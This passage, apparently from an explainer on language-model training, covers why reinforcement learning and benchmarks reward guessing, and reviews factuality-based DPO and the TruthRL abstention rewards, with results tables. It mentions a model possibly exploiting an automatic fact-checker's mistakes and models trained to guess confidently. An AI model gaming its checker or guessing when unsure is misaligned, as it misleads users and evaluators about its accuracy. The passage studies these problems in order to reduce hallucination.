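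There is still a good theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to damage calibration, even if every reward is accurate. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, so for all of them it gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4. A is right for 60% of these questions and B for the other 40%. If only correct answers earn a point, choosing A and B in those proportions earns 0.52 points on average, while always choosing A earns 0.6. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the ideal model would choose A about 92% of the time, although A would still be right only 60% of the time.

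The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and SFT penalizes such overconfidence. If scaling a group of probabilities by a common factor would make them fit the data better, it would also lower the loss, so further training should make that correction. In principle, SFT should therefore do less damage, but a model trained for many passes over the same demonstrations, as InstructGPT's SFT models were, can also become overconfident.

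A poorly calibrated model can also be truthful. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must make some errors, so a model that never makes them can't be calibrated in their sense. Their example is a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never says anything false, but its probabilities are very different from those of ordinary text. The GPT-4 result therefore shows that the model's probabilities became a worse guide to its accuracy, not that its answers became less true.

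### Why guessing pays on most tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues mainly that training and testing both reward guessing. Errors begin in pretraining, because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

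Later training could teach models to abstain from such questions, but most tests don't reward abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

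They propose that each question state how confident the model should be before it answers. For a threshold $t$, a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for an answer that is right with probability $p$ is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, as in the example at the start of this section. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) With that penalty and a judge who catches every error, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the judge catches half the errors, the threshold falls to 50%. If the judge catches a quarter or fewer, guessing never loses.

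This argument applies to SFT as much as to reinforcement learning. A developer who chooses among SFT models by their benchmark accuracy will favor the ones that guess. SFT data with an answer to every question also contains no examples of abstaining. In reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing directly during training.

Human preferences don't have to reward guessing. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, seems to have favored hedging. Whether preference training encourages guessing depends on how judges compare a cautious answer with a confident one they can't verify. Kalai and colleagues analyzed automatic scoring, so their results don't show how human judges make that comparison.

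### Preferences based on checked facts

Preference training can also use pairs in which a fact-check, not a person, decides which answer is better.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They used FActScore to check the claims in every text against Wikipedia. For every pair of texts on the same prompt, they marked the one with the higher share of supported claims as preferred, then trained on these pairs with DPO.

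They also tried a version that needed no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a base model, and scored the claim by the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This method rewards claims on which the model's answers are consistent, so it is closer to rewarding honesty than truth. It couldn't correct a misconception that the model had learned thoroughly.

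The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on new people and medical conditions. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat, its own assistant, with RLHF on human preferences. Each cell gives the average numbers of correct and false claims, followed by the percentage correct.

| Training | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 / 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 / 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 / 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 / 63.6% |
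| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 / 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 / 78.3% |
| DPO, claims scored by the model's consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 / 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 / 70.4% |

Llama 2 Chat's biographies contained more correct claims than the SFT model's, but also more false ones. Its medical answers were shorter and no more accurate. This comparison is loose because Meta's training differed in many other ways. Training the SFT model with DPO on checked claims cut its false claims by about 60% in biographies and by half in medical answers, and produced more correct claims in both.

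The training and the test used the same kind of automatic check, so the model might have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check answers from an older model, Llama 1 7B, against Wikipedia. In these human checks, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers, so most of the improvement was real.

Automatic checks also made the data affordable. Tian and colleagues cite a project in which professional fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each biography, and checking 505 of them cost roughly $2,000. At about $4 each, checking all 2,960 training biographies by hand would have cost nearly $12,000. An ordinary comparison in AlpacaFarm cost 30 cents. Reliably checking whether an answer is true usually costs much more than asking people which answer they prefer.

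Training only for accuracy has drawbacks. GPT-4 rated the fact-trained model's answers as less conversational than the SFT model's in 78% of cases for Llama 1 and 66% for Llama 2. Lin and colleagues tested similar methods and report that these methods made models worse at following instructions. DPO on preferences for helpfulness and accuracy together improved both. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) proposes combining the two in one dataset by labeling answers as factual or not and correcting the pairs in which the preferred answer conflicts with those labels.

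### Scoring "I don't know" separately

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *TruthRL* whether reinforcement learning encourages guessing when the reward treats admitting ignorance as an error. They trained with GRPO under two rewards. The right-or-wrong reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward instead gave 0 for abstaining.

Suppose one sampled answer to a question is wrong and another is "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong reward, both earn −1, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward, "I don't know" scores higher and becomes more likely. If the other answer is correct instead, "I don't know" scores lower and becomes less likely.

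The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The researchers put the "I don't know" labels on training questions that the model got wrong in all 256 samples.

| Training | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
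| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| RLHF | 20.7 / 57.8 / 21.5 | 42.9 / 49.6 / 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers, but it almost eliminated abstaining. Without documents, the share of correct answers rose by 4.6 points and the share of wrong ones by 10.2. The three-way reward reduced wrong answers to about a third of the right-or-wrong figure, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 5.7 points. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the right-or-wrong model first, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument.

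Without documents, SFT on correct answers did worse than the released model, which fits the argument that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to make things up. RLHF on preferences did not consistently improve truthfulness. It lowered the error rate by 4.5 points with documents but raised it by 4.7 points without them. However, this RLHF model was only a baseline for a competing method, and all the versions started from a chat model that Meta had already trained on preferences.

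How often the model abstains depends on the points the developer assigns. Wei and colleagues tried three rewards for abstaining on CRAG, one of the four benchmarks. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should make answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. As the reward increased, abstentions rose as expected, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and correct ones from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%.

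The model also learned when to abstain more accurately from reinforcement learning than from SFT. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, which were unlike the training questions, the model trained by SFT with "I don't know" labels abstained 91.3% of the time and solved only 2.4% of the problems. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained 2.7% of the time and solved 84.6%, up from 83.0% before training. The SFT baselines may have been weak, since ordinary SFT also cut the model's score to 16.3%.

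The algorithm mattered more here than in the work on biographies, where DPO was enough for a large improvement. With documents, DPO on a fixed set of answers left 51.1% of answers wrong on average. Repeating DPO with new answers lowered the error rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. GRPO, which samples new answers throughout training, left 18.8% wrong.

Even a reward for factual correctness depends on how accurate the checker is. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer was correct. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG's questions and gave virtually no correct answers. When a checker rejects correct answers, training discourages the model from answering questions it could get right. Missed errors have the opposite effect and encourage guessing.
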